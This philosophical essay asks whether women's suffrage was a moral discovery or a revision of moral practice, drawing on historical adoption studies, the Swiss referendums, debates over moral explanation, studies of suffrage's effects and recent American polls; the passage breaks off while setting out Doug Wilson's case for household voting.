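His story begins with nomadic hunter-gatherers, and he reports that no known group of them lets one grown man give direct orders to another. Anthropologists infer that our ancestors at some point ganged up on the strongest males and kept them down. Farming later made large armies and rulers possible, and hierarchical states conquered or absorbed their neighbours. Most people in these states disliked being bullied, so they pushed for better treatment whenever they had the chance. If this is right, the modern trend is partly a return to older values, and people did not start out with the thoroughly bad values that Huemer describes.

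Cofnas thinks women's position improved through self-interest and empathy. Men could dominate women by physical strength, and for much of history they saw no need to consider what women wanted. But most men cared about some women, so when women demanded better treatment, some men listened. Women made these demands partly because they had seen men win theirs, as de Gouges had during the French Revolution.

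Cofnas asks why those men, if they had recognised a truth about equality, failed to see that it applied to women. He concludes that they were acting in their own interest, and that we have no reason to think the women who followed them were doing anything else. This conclusion is too quick, because Condorcet belonged to the group that stood to lose its monopoly and still saw that the principle applied to women. People can also have a selfish reason for believing something true, as an innocent prisoner does when she insists on her innocence.

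Empathy does not easily explain the timing. Men in 1700 presumably loved their wives and daughters about as much as men in 1900 did, yet hardly anyone in 1700 proposed letting women vote. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth raises a related doubt in *A genealogy of emancipatory values* (2020). Eighteenth-century readers across Europe wept over novels about women, and one French officer told Rousseau that he would gladly have died while reading about the death of the heroine of *Julie*. Smyth doubts that this feeling had any real effect on how the officer treated women. Cofnas's better explanation of the timing is that women were slow to gain the political influence to press their demands.

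The debunking premise is that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth. Cofnas says that self-interest leads each group to promote beliefs that suit it, and that the most powerful group's beliefs prevail. Empathy evolved because it helped animals look after their relatives and trade favours. This worsens the problem of luck that realists about non-natural moral facts already face. But self-interest already drives moral learning in Railton's account, and empathy often responds to real suffering, which for a naturalist is part of what makes a law unjust. Empathy also favours relatives and friends, though, so it does little to show that everyone counts equally.

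Cofnas points out that people in most countries now accept, at least in principle, that all citizens should have equal standing, but no mainstream politician proposes to share a country's wealth with foreigners according to need. Huemer would call this limit a remaining bias. It could equally mean that people have agreed on a rule for living together in a state and have not discovered anything about persons in general.

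### How separate were the decisions?

Cofnas concludes that agreement alone supports neither side, because both expect it. That conclusion would be less convincing if many countries had arrived at women's suffrage without outside influence, so we need to know how they came to adopt it.

The sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan studied 133 countries between 1890 and 1990 in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (1997). They used event history analysis to estimate how likely a country without women's suffrage was to adopt it in a given year, and how that likelihood varied with conditions inside and outside the country. They analysed the years up to 1930 separately from the later ones, and found that political conditions and organisations within a country mattered less as the century went on, while its links with the rest of the world mattered more. In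 their view, people everywhere had come to take votes for women for granted as part of being a nation-state.

Paxton, Hughes and Green applied the same kind of method to more than 150 countries in *The International Women’s Movement and Women’s Political Representation, 1893–2003*. They looked at suffrage, the first woman in parliament and later growth in women's share of seats. Growing international pressure to include women and changes in the international women's movement's demands help to explain these gains.

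Teele sorts countries by how women got the vote:

| Route | Share of countries | Who decided about women? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, after some men already had the vote | 44% | Usually the country's own lawmakers or voters, as a separate question |
| Imposed by a colonial power or an occupier | 28% | Outsiders |
| Universal, with men and women included together when voting began | 15% | The founders of the electoral system, as part of a larger decision |
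| Hybrid, often in a new constitution after a dictatorship | 14% | The authors of the new constitution, in many cases |

The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. In more than a quarter of countries, the original law reflects a foreign government's view, so we can't count it as the local people's own conclusion. The universal group, at 15%, comes closest to the share of countries that adopted women's suffrage along with their first national franchise. Teele also reports that every new constitution since 1950 that gave men the vote gave it to women on the same terms. People who drafted a constitution in 1960 had a standard model to follow and may never have debated whether to include women.

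Countries that copied their neighbours are harder to count, because governments seldom say they are copying. Even the 44% in the gradual group were not isolated, since campaigners in different countries wrote to one another and read the same books. Teele argues that politicians in these countries were often thinking about the next election. In Turkey, women gained the vote without a mass campaign.

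Huemer can fairly reply that scientific knowledge spreads in the same way, since most of us believe the experts about the age of the earth. But a laboratory in Japan can repeat a measurement made in France and get a different answer if the French were wrong. Legislators could repeat part of the test for women's suffrage by looking at New Zealand and seeing that families had not fallen apart. That showed that some predictions about the vote were false. It didn't show that women had a claim to the vote all along, and a pragmatist would say the legislators had simply seen that the new arrangement worked.

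Cofnas describes hunter-gatherers from the Amazon to Australia who had no contact with one another and all refused to let one man rule the rest. This may be the most nearly independent agreement we know of. Women in these groups typically had less political influence than men, although they were much better off than women in later farming societies. So these separate peoples agreed on something like political equality for men but did not extend it fully to women.

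More recent history is also awkward for the realist, because for thousands of years states with little or no contact with one another kept most women out of public office. If agreement between separate societies is evidence of truth, this agreement was evidence that women should be excluded, and it was more independent than today's. Huemer has a good answer, which is that men made these decisions and benefited from them. But if the rule-makers' interests explain the earlier agreement, his critics can ask whether women's interests and votes explain the present one.

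### Wealth, schooling and belief in equality

Laws are a poor guide to what people believe, so surveys are useful. The World Values Survey has asked people in almost 100 countries about their values over some 40 years. The Blog of the APA describes one of its measures, support for "emancipative values", which include freedom of choice, equal opportunities and opposition to discrimination on grounds such as sex and race. Support has risen in nearly every country surveyed, but average support in Sweden is still three times as high as in Nigeria.

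The best predictors of a country's average are how well off, educated and connected its people are, where "connected" means having access to information from their fellow citizens. These conditions are better predictors than the country's main religion or location. This supports Hopster's claim that shared social changes explain the shared values. It also weakens Huemer's objection about aristocrats, because a few secure people in a poor society may behave differently from a whole population that has become secure.

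The finding is compatible with all three readings. Schooling and paid work bring new needs, which fits the revision reading, and make women's abilities visible, which fits the factual-correction reading. A defender of discovery can say that people with more knowledge and more contact with others are better placed to see the truth. But the measure covers much more than voting, and it doesn't fit the dates of suffrage very well. Switzerland was rich and well educated long before 1971, while India's constitution of 1950 gave every adult the vote when most could not read.

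### Smyth's argument and the charge of circularity

Smyth develops the last of these interpretations, that better conditions lead to truer beliefs. He contrasts emancipatory values, which favour freeing people from domination, with "natural order" values, according to which people at the bottom of society belong there because they are naturally inferior. He argues that emancipatory values spread once people began paying attention to their inner lives, had more money and knowledge, and could travel and organise. In his account, severe oppression then provoked them to resist.

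His examples show how much resources mattered. About 300,000 German peasants rebelled in 1524–25, and the authorities killed some 100,000 of them. Most participants in the German and Austrian revolutions of 1848 faced nothing worse than exile. Women in the north of England who heard about the campaign for women's rights could take a train to London and join it, which their grandmothers could not have done.

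Smyth then argues, in outline:

1. Natural order values generally flourish only where most people cannot fully use their ordinary abilities to think, feel and act together.
2. Emancipatory values flourish where people can use these abilities more fully.
3. In mathematics, science and other fields of knowledge, true beliefs don't depend on holding such abilities back.
4. So emancipatory values are better justified than the natural order values they replaced.

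One worry is that we approve of wealth, schooling and free discussion because we already hold emancipatory values. Smyth tries to avoid this. He says a defence of our values must not count their success as a sign of progress, since a slave-owner could defend slavery in the same way. He wants signs of progress that someone with other moral views could recognise, just as a person who doubts modern theories of disease can still see that people live longer.

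I think it's easy to confuse two questions here, whether Smyth assumes his conclusion and whether an opponent has to accept his premises.

His premises don't include the claim that women or slaves should be free, so the argument is not circular in the plain sense.

An opponent can still reject the premises. A believer in natural order thinks moral judgement belongs to a capable few, so he won't be troubled that most people in his ideal society can't develop their minds. We count this as a defect only if we think most people's judgement is worth having, which is already close to believing in their equality. The comparison with other fields is also less secure than Smyth suggests. Greek geometry flourished in societies with slavery, where most people were poor and few women had any schooling. Smyth can answer that mathematics has advanced much faster since then, but the Greek case shows that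 a subject can progress while most people are shut out of it.

The Blog of the APA also questions whether moral knowledge grows under the same conditions as science. People may learn more about right and wrong from being poor, or from living in a small group where everyone knows everyone else. It describes the philosopher Dan Lowe's suggestion for settling this, which is to start with a change that nearly everyone accepts as progress, such as the abolition of slavery, find out what conditions produced it, and then trust other beliefs that arise in similar conditions. This would help against someone who condemns slavery but opposes equality for women, though it would not persuade a consistent defender of natural order, who rejects the moral judgement that abolition was progress.

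For women's suffrage, Smyth's conditions matter most because they let women take part in the inquiry. Women's participation is a reason to trust the modern view more than Fox's. But realists and pragmatists both value that participation, so it doesn't show whether the modern view is a discovery or a better solution to a shared problem.

### How much the agreement counts for

Agreement among countries is much stronger evidence of discovery if they reached it independently. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each country has a 0.9 chance of accepting women's suffrage on the discovery reading and a 0.7 chance on the revision reading, and that we start with even odds. If ten countries accept it independently, the probability of discovery rises to about 92.5%. If one country accepts it and nine copy the first, it rises only to about 56%. The real case lies between these extremes, but the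 studies of adoption put it much nearer the second, especially after 1930.

Women's suffrage spread to farming countries as well as industrial ones, although their needs were very different. Addams's argument about city milk and rubbish, for example, would have meant little in a village without either service. This agreement doesn't have to reflect a shared moral discovery or a shared need, because farming countries often got women's suffrage from a colonial power or as part of a standard constitution. The early adopters are better evidence because they had fewer examples to follow, but there were only a handful, most of them English-speaking and in close touch with one another.

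Worldwide agreement therefore gives the discovery reading slight support at best, and little help in choosing between revision and factual correction. It weakens Huemer's version of discovery, in which less biased thinkers lead the way by intuition, more than it weakens the naturalist version. His critics' explanations include women's complaints, schooling and growing power to organise, and a naturalist can accept each of these as a way people found out what exclusion was doing to women.

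## Why women got the vote, and what it changed

In most countries, women got the vote from men who already had it. These men may have come to see that they were wronging women, or they may have wanted something for themselves. If self-interest explains nearly all their decisions, suffrage laws are poor evidence of what anyone had come to believe about justice.

### What politicians stood to gain

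In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), Teele studied Britain, the United States and France, where some men could vote before any women could. She argues that politicians in power extended the vote when they faced strong competition and expected enough women to support their party. A large suffrage movement made them more likely to do so, because it gave them some idea of how women would vote and could help bring the new voters to the polls.

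The French Chamber of Deputies voted for women's suffrage in 1919, but the Senate rejected it three years later. Many senators belonged to the anticlerical Radical party and feared that women would vote as their priests advised. In Chile, suffrage attracted conservatives because they hoped women would vote that way. The leading Chilean feminist Amanda Labarca hesitated because, as she wrote in a 1922 letter quoted by Teele, she wondered whether women's votes would strengthen the clerical party.

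Teele also looked at who was in power when women gained the vote in thirty-two countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia. The heads of state were almost evenly divided between left, centre and right, so women did not gain the vote only under progressive governments. This is a rough measure, though, because a conservative government may pass a reform it dislikes when it sees that the reform is coming anyway, as Teele thinks Canada's did in 1917–18.

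*Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski 2009) uses a dataset of voting rules around the world since the first representative institutions to test which conditions accompanied the extension of the vote to the poor and to women. The poor mostly gained the vote when the people in power feared revolution. Extensions to women seem to have had more to do with elections, because parties that already competed for workers' votes began to look for an advantage among women. Przeworski left out the United States, where the rules differed from state to state.

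The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that the poor got the vote because elites feared revolution. They said that this theory did not apply to women and that social values probably mattered more in women's suffrage.

Some of Przeworski's figures are hard to reconcile with the factual-correction reading. In the first years of the twentieth century, fewer than 3% of adult women in Germany, Denmark, France and Sweden had non-manual jobs, and the share passed 5% in all four only after the First World War. Danish women gained the vote in 1915 and German women in 1918, so most men there had seen few women doing professional or office work. They could still have learned about women's abilities from, for example, women who ran farms or led campaigns.

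Not everyone thinks politicians can predict how new voters will behave. The political scientist Corrine McConnaughy's 2013 history of the American campaign, which opens with the chapter *Bringing Politics Back In*, explains the reform through state politics. In her account, parties usually acted because men who could already vote demanded it, often through farmers' or labour organisations. If she is right, we still have to explain why those men wanted women to vote, and their reasons may have been moral.

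Electoral advantage also can't explain which groups politicians consider enfranchising. A party might do very well among twelve-year-olds, but no party proposes to give them the vote. By 1918 politicians could treat women as possible voters, which Fox and his colleagues had not done, so something other than party competition must have changed. *Redefining the Nation*, a paper on franchise reform, similarly argues against treating ideas about who belongs to the political community as by-products of other causes. Party advantage may therefore explain much of the timing of women's suffrage without explaining why it had become a serious option.

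### Swiss men vote twice

Swiss men voted on women's suffrage in national referendums in 1959 and 1971. Unlike politicians, who may win seats by enfranchising women, these voters had no seats to gain, and each man who voted yes was helping to halve the weight of his own vote. Switzerland had given all men the vote in 1848, earlier than any other modern democracy, according to Studer's *Universal Suffrage and Direct Democracy*. Horizons' *Democratic participation doesn’t always promote equality* (2026) reports that the Swiss system has been described as a democratic paradox because people who already have a right decide whether to share it.

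A dispute about civil defence led to the vote of 1959. As Rielle (2010) recounts in *«Der Staat, das ist der Mann»*, the government had put off women's suffrage for almost forty years and still considered it too early in 1951. In the mid-1950s it wanted to make civil defence service compulsory for women. Women's associations replied that there should be no duties without rights and threatened to campaign against the plan. The government presented its suffrage proposal nine days before the referendum on civil defence.

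Both houses of parliament approved the proposal by large majorities, but some members who voted for it opposed women's suffrage. They wanted Swiss men to decide, and some openly hoped that a clear no would end the discussion for a long time.

Opponents said that women did not want the vote, and that it would harm family life and open the door to Bolshevism. They also pointed out that women did no military service. When supporters replied that women's suffrage had done no harm abroad, opponents answered that Switzerland was a special case. Swiss voters decide on particular laws as well as electing a parliament, and opponents claimed that this took special political ability.

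Supporters used arguments that fit both main readings. They said that justice and democracy required equality. They also said that women had taken on economic duties much like men's, and that giving them the vote would adapt the law to changed economic and social conditions.

| | 1959 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes | 323,727 (33%) | 621,109 (66%) |
| No votes | 654,939 (67%) | 323,882 (34%) |
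| Cantons in favour, counting half-cantons separately | 3 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Yes share in Geneva | 60% | 91% |
| Yes share in Vaud | 51% | 84% |
| Yes share in Neuchâtel | 52% | 82% |

The national figures for 1959 come from the Swiss Parliament, and the cantonal ones from Le News' *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021). The 1971 figures come from the official count in the Swiss Federal Council's *Bericht des Bundesrates an die Bundesversammlung betreffend das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung* (1971). The 1971 result nearly reversed the 1959 one, with about as many men voting no as had voted yes twelve years earlier.

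### What changed in twelve years

Older opponents died and younger men came of age, but this can't explain the whole change. Suppose that a fifth of the men who voted in 1959 had died by 1971, all of them no voters, and that a quarter of the voters in 1971 were new and all voted yes. If everyone else voted as before, the yes share would have risen only to about 56%. These assumptions must greatly exaggerate the effect of generational change, so some men who had voted no in 1959 must have changed sides or stayed at home.

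By 1971 Swiss men had more evidence about women's suffrage than in 1959. Vaud introduced it for cantonal affairs on the day of the 1959 referendum, Neuchâtel and Geneva soon followed, and by 1971 ten cantons had done so. Rielle, in *Das Ende der Männerdemokratie* (2010), reports that supporters cited these cantons to show that women were able to take part and that no upheaval had followed. Women there were voting on particular laws, which answered the claim that direct democracy made Switzerland a special case. Some opponents still argued in 1971 that direct democracy required knowledge women could not acquire, but their reason was now that jobs and housework left women too little time. These men, at least, don't seem to have based their opinion on the evidence.

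It is hard to tell how much local experience mattered to other men. In Geneva, Vaud and Neuchâtel the yes share rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, about the same as nationally, but these cantons started higher and so had less room to rise. The no share fell by more than three quarters in Geneva and by only about half nationally. Geneva was already the canton most in favour, though, so it may have changed for other reasons.

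Religion mattered as well. In *How Vatican II influenced female enfranchisement* (2017), the economist Anna Maria Koukal used Swiss voting data from 1919 to 1984 to study the effect of the Second Vatican Council, the meeting of Catholic bishops held from 1962 to 1965. She found that support for women's suffrage rose more in Catholic municipalities than in Protestant ones after the council. Comparing the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as television or economic growth, but not the effect of something else that happened to Catholics at the same time.

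In 1965 the Second Vatican Council condemned discrimination on grounds of sex as contrary to God's intent. A Catholic who changed his vote on women's suffrage for this reason may not have learned anything new about women or worked out a principle for himself. Defenders of the discovery reading can say he learned a moral truth from an authority, as most people learn astronomy. But he would presumably have trusted the bishops just as much if they had said the opposite, so his change of mind is weak evidence that they were right.

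Direct democracy may have both helped and hindered women. Koukal and Eichenberger (2017), in *Explaining a Paradox of Democracy*, compared referendums in which men voted on women's suffrage in municipalities with different institutions. Their results fit the idea that strong local democracy makes men more willing to share political rights but also gives them more to lose by sharing, because they decide more by voting. Which effect is stronger depends on the conditions of the vote. If this is right, some men voted no to protect their own influence, regardless of what they thought was fair.

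Pressure from abroad also played a part. In 1968 the government planned to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation about women's political rights. Women's associations protested, and in 1969 the upper house rejected the plan, so the government prepared a new referendum. Kurt Bächtold, a member of the upper house, said that the lack of women's suffrage had become a worldwide curiosity. Seitz adds in *Am 7. Februar 1971 macht die Schweiz einen grossen demokratischen Schritt* that opponents kept fairly quiet during the campaign because a yes seemed likely and nobody wanted to offend future women voters. One conservative politician from Appenzell said that people don't always have to be enthusiastic when they vote yes.

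Two statements from the time suggest different views of the reform. The Zurich newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger*, quoted by Rielle, wrote that nothing could justify women's exclusion "nowadays", which implies that something once had. Ferruccio Bolla, president of the upper house, called the reform "a belated act of justice and wisdom", in words the Swiss Parliament has republished. Calling it belated implies that it was already due. Most Swiss men who voted yes left no record of which view they held.

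### Did women get the vote because their exclusion was unjust?

A moral explanation cites a moral property as a cause, as in "Swiss women got the vote because excluding them was unjust." "Swiss women got the vote because many men believed that excluding them was unjust" is not a moral explanation, since people can act on false beliefs. Realists and their critics can agree that beliefs about justice changed votes, but they disagree about whether the injustice itself helped to cause those beliefs or the reform.

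In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the philosopher Gilbert Harman compared two observations. A physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton". The best explanation of what she saw includes a real proton. A man turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and thinks that they are doing something wrong. Harman says that an explanation of the man's thought needs to mention the burning cat and his upbringing and moral outlook, but doesn't need to suppose that the act really is wrong.

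Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) by asking whether the man would still have thought the act wrong if it had not been wrong. For the act not to be wrong, something else about it would have to be different. Perhaps the cat would feel no pain, or the children would be trying to save it from something worse. The man might well not have condemned them then, so the wrongness does seem to affect what he thinks. Harman might object that a man with a bad moral theory would see wrongness where there is none. As Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains, Sturgeon accepts this but points out that a physicist with a bad theory would make false observations too.

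We can apply Sturgeon's test to Switzerland by supposing that excluding women from the vote had not been unjust. On the naturalist version of the discovery reading, women's lives would then have been different. For example, the laws might have served them as well as they served men, and nobody would have treated them as inferiors. Women's associations would have had much less to protest about, and the reform might never have happened. So the injustice passes the test. But on the rationalist version, excluding women would be unjust however well the laws served them. To imagine it as just, we would have to imagine that a basic moral principle was false, and it is unclear what would follow from that.

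Slavery is very old, but strong and widespread opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, chiefly in Britain, France and North America. Sturgeon, who also used slavery as an example, suggested that this was partly because slavery in the American colonies was much worse than most earlier kinds. By the same reasoning, women's suffrage should have come first where women's exclusion was worst. Giving all men the vote is one way to make that exclusion worse, because every woman then ranks below every man. Bolla made this point in parliament when he said that in Swiss federal law "even the best of women is inferior to the lowliest of men". But Swiss women had been in that position since 1848 and waited longer for the vote than women in almost any other European country, so by this measure the severity of the injustice does not explain when it ended.

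Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, gave a fuller moral explanation of the end of slavery. According to *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays by Joshua Cohen*, a review of his later book, he holds that slavery was unjust because it conflicted with slaves' material well-being, autonomy and dignity. This conflict also weakened slavery, because it led slaves to resist and other people to object. The facts that made slavery unjust therefore helped to end it. If we carry the argument over to suffrage, it runs:

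1. Excluding women from politics set back their material interests, their control over their own lives and their standing as equals.
2. These facts made the exclusion unjust.
3. The same facts led women to protest and made the exclusion harder to maintain.
4. So the injustice of the exclusion is part of the explanation of why it ended.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. Slave-owners needed constant force to make people work and to stop them running away, so resistance was a heavy burden on them. Men could keep women out of elections with almost no effort. Campaigners also had to persuade many women that exclusion was an injury. The civil defence dispute supports Cohen's argument better, because the Swiss government needed women's cooperation and women's associations threatened to withhold it over their lack of a vote. Even so, their protest produced only the referendum of 1959,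 which they lost.

Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, argues that Harman and Sturgeon led the debate to the wrong question, which was whether moral facts are relevant to explaining events. Relevance isn't enough, because realists argue that we should believe in whatever belongs to the *best* explanation of our experience. They therefore have to show that an explanation with moral facts is better than its rivals, and Leiter sees no reason to think it is. For suffrage, the rival explanation would include laws that harmed women, their anger about these laws, party competition, the bishops and the embarrassment of being an exception. Someone who knew these facts could explain the reform without deciding whether excluding women was unjust.

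A naturalist such as Luco may reply, as Railton did with his example of valence, that injustice consists of such facts, so they can't compete with it as an explanation. But physicists could explain valence by the structure of the atom because they had good evidence about atoms. A realist needs a comparable reason to identify injustice with neglected interests, and the success of the moral explanation can't be that reason if the explanation succeeds only when the two are identical.

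Another reply is that we would lose something by giving up moral explanations. Putnam made a similar point about a square peg that won't go through a round hole. We could in principle explain this by listing the positions of all the atoms, but an explanation by shape is better because it also covers pegs made of other materials. Similarly, "it was unjust" might pick out what an English wage law has in common with a Swiss election rule. To be useful in this way, the concept of injustice would have to support a reliable generalisation, such as that unjust institutions tend to break down. The history of women's exclusion offers little support for this generalisation, since the exclusion lasted for thousands of years and ended earliest in places, such as New Zealand, where women were relatively well placed to organise.

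Realists can still make the more modest claim that injustice may be a standing condition, one that contributes to change only when something else triggers it, much as a forest has to be dry before lightning can set it on fire. But pragmatists can say the same about unmet needs, without mentioning moral facts. Moral explanations of women's suffrage are therefore compatible with what we know, but they don't favor the discovery reading over the revision reading.

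### What women's votes changed

The American states are useful for studying the effects of women's suffrage because they introduced it at different times, mostly between 1890 and 1920. Researchers can compare changes in states that had just introduced it with changes in states that had not yet.

In "Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History" (2008), the economist Grant Miller studied how suffrage laws affected child deaths. When these laws passed, scientists had recently shown that germs cause disease, and public health workers could save many children by teaching families to wash their hands, boil milk and keep food clean. Miller found that local spending on public health rose by about a third within a year of a suffrage law, and that much of the money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8% to 15%, which would mean about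 20,000 fewer child deaths a year nationwide.

Miller strengthened his case by showing that deaths fell only from infectious childhood diseases that hygiene can prevent, such as diarrhoea. If richer or more progressive states had been getting healthier in general, we would expect deaths from other causes to have fallen too. His findings also support Addams's argument about city mothers.

Like similar studies, his has the weakness that states did not introduce women's suffrage at random, and reformers who won votes for women may have won other reforms at the same time. Later work by statisticians and economists, including Andrew Goodman-Bacon's 2021 paper, raised a more technical concern. Suppose that women's votes kept reducing child deaths in Colorado for decades after 1893. If a researcher compares Colorado with a state that changed its law in 1918, Colorado's continuing improvement will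 make the effect in the later state look too small. In some cases this error can even make a benefit look like a harm.

In "Did Women's Suffrage Change the Size and Scope of Government?" (1999), John Lott and Lawrence Kenny used state budgets from 1870 to 1940 to estimate that women's suffrage raised state spending by about 14% immediately and by 28% after 45 years, as more women got used to voting. Members of Congress from states that gave women the vote also began to vote more liberally. Lott and Kenny thought women preferred more public insurance because they were more averse to risk and because those raising children alone were more likely to need it.

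Przeworski objects that Lott and Kenny ignored selection bias. A state whose people already wanted more public spending might have given women the vote sooner, and spending would then have risen anyway. This is a little unfair, because Lott and Kenny did compare states that chose women's suffrage with those that the Nineteenth Amendment forced to adopt it in 1920, and found that spending rose in both. But the second group all changed in the same year, shortly after a world war and while many states were building roads and high schools. Przeworski's stronger point is that even if women's votes did increase spending, this is no evidence that the men who supported women's suffrage wanted more spending.

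Other studies have found effects on spending in Europe. Toke Aidt and Bianca Dallal (2008) studied six Western European countries between 1869 and 1960 and estimated that women's suffrage raised social spending by 0.6% to 1.2% of national income in the short run, and by several times as much in the long run. Burton Abrams and Russell Settle (1999) estimated that it raised Swiss welfare spending by 28%. The Swiss estimate is less convincing because it depends largely on one country around one date.

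In "Women's Suffrage and Children's Education" (2021), Esra Kose, Elira Kuka and Na'ama Shenhav compared Americans who were young children when women in their state gained the vote with people who were older at the time. Those who spent more of their childhood under women's suffrage stayed in school longer. The gains were large for children from disadvantaged backgrounds, especially Black children and white children in the South. Many of these children also earned more as adults, but Black people from the South did not. The researchers think that higher spending on schools explains most of the extra education, and that better health in early childhood may have helped.

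In "Municipal Housekeeping" (2015), Celeste Carruthers and Marianne Wanamaker attributed up to a third of the rise in Southern school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the Nineteenth Amendment. But most Black women in the South still couldn't vote, and white schools gained far more than Black schools, so women's suffrage widened the gap in spending. The two studies can both be right, because a small increase may do a lot for children whose schools have almost nothing. Together they suggest that the benefits went mainly to groups whose women could vote, but also reached some children whose mothers could not.

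The vote may also have changed how women lived, apart from any new laws. Slotwinski and Stutzer (2019) studied this in Switzerland, where the cantons introduced women's suffrage at different times from 1959 onwards, so women born in the same year gained the vote at different ages. They found that political rights led more women to take paid work and invest in education, and weakened marriages. Policy changes are less likely to explain these results because Switzerland had already made its main reforms in health, education and social security by the time women gained the vote. But the cantons that moved first were probably changing in other ways too, and the researchers acknowledge that the struggle for suffrage was partly a reflection of social change.

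### What if nothing had improved?

Most of these effects are improvements if we care about children and women's freedom. They matter most directly to the revision reading, because if moral progress means solving problems, then saving thousands of children a year is a large part of the case for calling women's suffrage progress. Kitcher wants people to test proposals by living under them, and these studies are part of such a test, although they came long after people had to decide whether women should vote.

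The effects of suffrage also matter to naturalists such as Railton. Miller and Kose's team both mainly measured effects on children. Their results show that excluding women from voting was bad for children, but a government could in principle have paid for hygiene and schools without letting women vote. The Swiss results are closer to what a naturalist needs because they concern women's own lives.

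On the rationalist version of the discovery reading, women would have had the same claim to the vote even if child mortality had stayed the same or risen. This view is appealing because nobody thinks men's right to vote depends on whether their votes have made children healthier, and no government would take the vote from men if a study showed that they hadn't. Condorcet would have said that we can't apply a test to women that we refuse to apply to men.

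Pragmatists can accept this comparison if they count being shut out as a grievance in itself, but they then need to say why this grievance matters more than the trouble the remedy might cause. Suppose that women's suffrage had raised child mortality. A rationalist would keep women's suffrage and look for another way to protect children. A pragmatist would probably do the same, on the grounds that women in an ideal conversation would hardly agree to give up their vote when other remedies were available. The rationalist can say that women have the right whether or not they would refuse to give it up.

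We also can't tell from the measured effects alone which changes count as improvements. Someone who wants generous public services will welcome the rise in spending that Lott and Kenny found, while someone who wants a small state will see the same rise as a drawback of women's suffrage. People can likewise see weakened marriages as freedom or as the harm to family life that Swiss opponents had predicted. A pragmatist needs some way to decide between these views, and Kitcher again answers that everyone affected should discuss them as equals. But then women's equal standing in that discussion can't depend on whether it finds that their votes did good.

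## What surveys show about the change today

Some Americans now want to end women's separate right to vote, more than a century after the Nineteenth Amendment. Two 2025 surveys give very different estimates of how many people agree.

### Three percent or twenty-three

*The Coming Battle Over Women's Suffrage*, by the political scientists Djupe and Walker, reports a survey of about 3,300 American adults in September and October 2025. More than a fifth agreed with repealing the Nineteenth Amendment, which the question described as establishing women's right to vote. About as many agreed with household voting, in which the head of a household casts one vote for everyone in it. About a month earlier, YouGov had found hardly any opposition to votes for women.

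| Survey | View | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | Women should not be allowed to vote | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| Djupe and Walker, September–October 2025 | The Nineteenth Amendment should be repealed | 22.6% | 28% | 18% |
| Djupe and Walker, September–October 2025 | Households should vote as units | 20.5% | 24.2% | 16.9% |

Public opinion can't have moved that far in a month, so most of the gap must come from how the researchers asked.

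The questions were about different things. Someone who favours household voting could truthfully tell YouGov that women should be allowed to vote, because a widow who heads her own household could still do so. Other people may have misread the question about repeal, because supporters of women's suffrage had to disagree with repeal to express their support. Confusing wording has distorted poll results before. In 1992 the Roper organisation asked Americans whether it seemed possible or impossible that the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened, and 22% said it seemed possible. When Roper asked again in plainer words, about 1% did.

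People also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of a similar group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. YouGov avoided this problem by asking whether women "should or should not" be allowed to vote.

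Some respondents also click without reading, or as a joke. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 12% of adults under 30 in one opt-in online survey said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. YouGov asked about men's right to vote as well as women's, which provides a rough check on such answers. Among people under 30, 4% said that women should not be allowed to vote and 4% said the same of men, so we can't infer much from the figure for women alone.

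Random clicking can't explain the whole gap, though. Suppose 3% of careful respondents favour repeal, and careless ones pick at random from five answers, two of which mean agreement. More than half the sample would have to be careless to reach 22.6%. If the careless respondents instead agree with every statement, about a fifth of the sample would be enough.

Djupe and Walker have some evidence that many of the answers were sincere. They also measured complementarianism, the belief that God gave men and women different roles, with men as leaders. Almost nobody who rejected this belief wanted household voting, while more than half of the men who held it most strongly did. This looks like a real pattern of belief, but people who agree with every statement would also score high on complementarianism and support repeal. The link would be more convincing if the scale included plenty of statements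 that complementarians would reject.

A later post, *Is It Just White Christian Nationalist Misogyny?* (Djupe and Walker, 2026), puts support for repeal at 20.7%, based on a survey of about 3,000 people in autumn 2025. Djupe and Walker don't say why this figure is lower. If they used the same survey but left out some 300 people, roughly four in ten of those people must have favoured repeal, which is about what random answers would produce. This is only a guess, because both sample sizes are rounded.

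Newer polls ask about gender more generally. In a February 2026 survey of 3,003 registered voters, The Argument's *The bros are more liberal than you think* (2026) found that 52% of men under 45 disagreed with a return to traditional gender roles, compared with 43% of older men. Only about 18% of both men and women agreed that women were taking jobs that should go to men. YouGov's *More than twice as many Americans say the country needs to go* reports that people who want more progress on gender equality outnumber, by over two to one, those who think it has gone too far. These results don't measure opinion on women's suffrage, but they make it hard to believe that nearly a quarter of Americans firmly oppose it.

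The number of committed opponents is therefore probably much closer to YouGov's figure. Djupe and Walker's results may still show that support for women's suffrage is shallower than 95% suggests, if some people who have never thought about repeal will agree to it when asked in a survey.

### The case for household voting

The best-known advocate of repeal is Doug Wilson, a pastor in Moscow, Idaho, whose small network of churches has the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as a member. In a National Public Radio interview, *Pastor Doug Wilson on why he believes the U.S. should be a*, Fadel (2026) asked him what he wanted in place of the amendment. Wilson described the system his church has used for four decades, in which heads of households vote and women cast about 7% of the votes.

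He gave his reasons more fully in a video quoted by Lykins, in *Pastor Doug Wilson Believes Giving Women the Right to Vote Has Hurt Families*. By the time women got the vote, he said, Americans had come to believe something false, that a nation is "nothing more than a collection of individuals". They thought they were giving the vote to women, but they were taking it away from families. With the unstated steps filled in, his argument runs:

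1. A nation consists of families, and not just of individuals.
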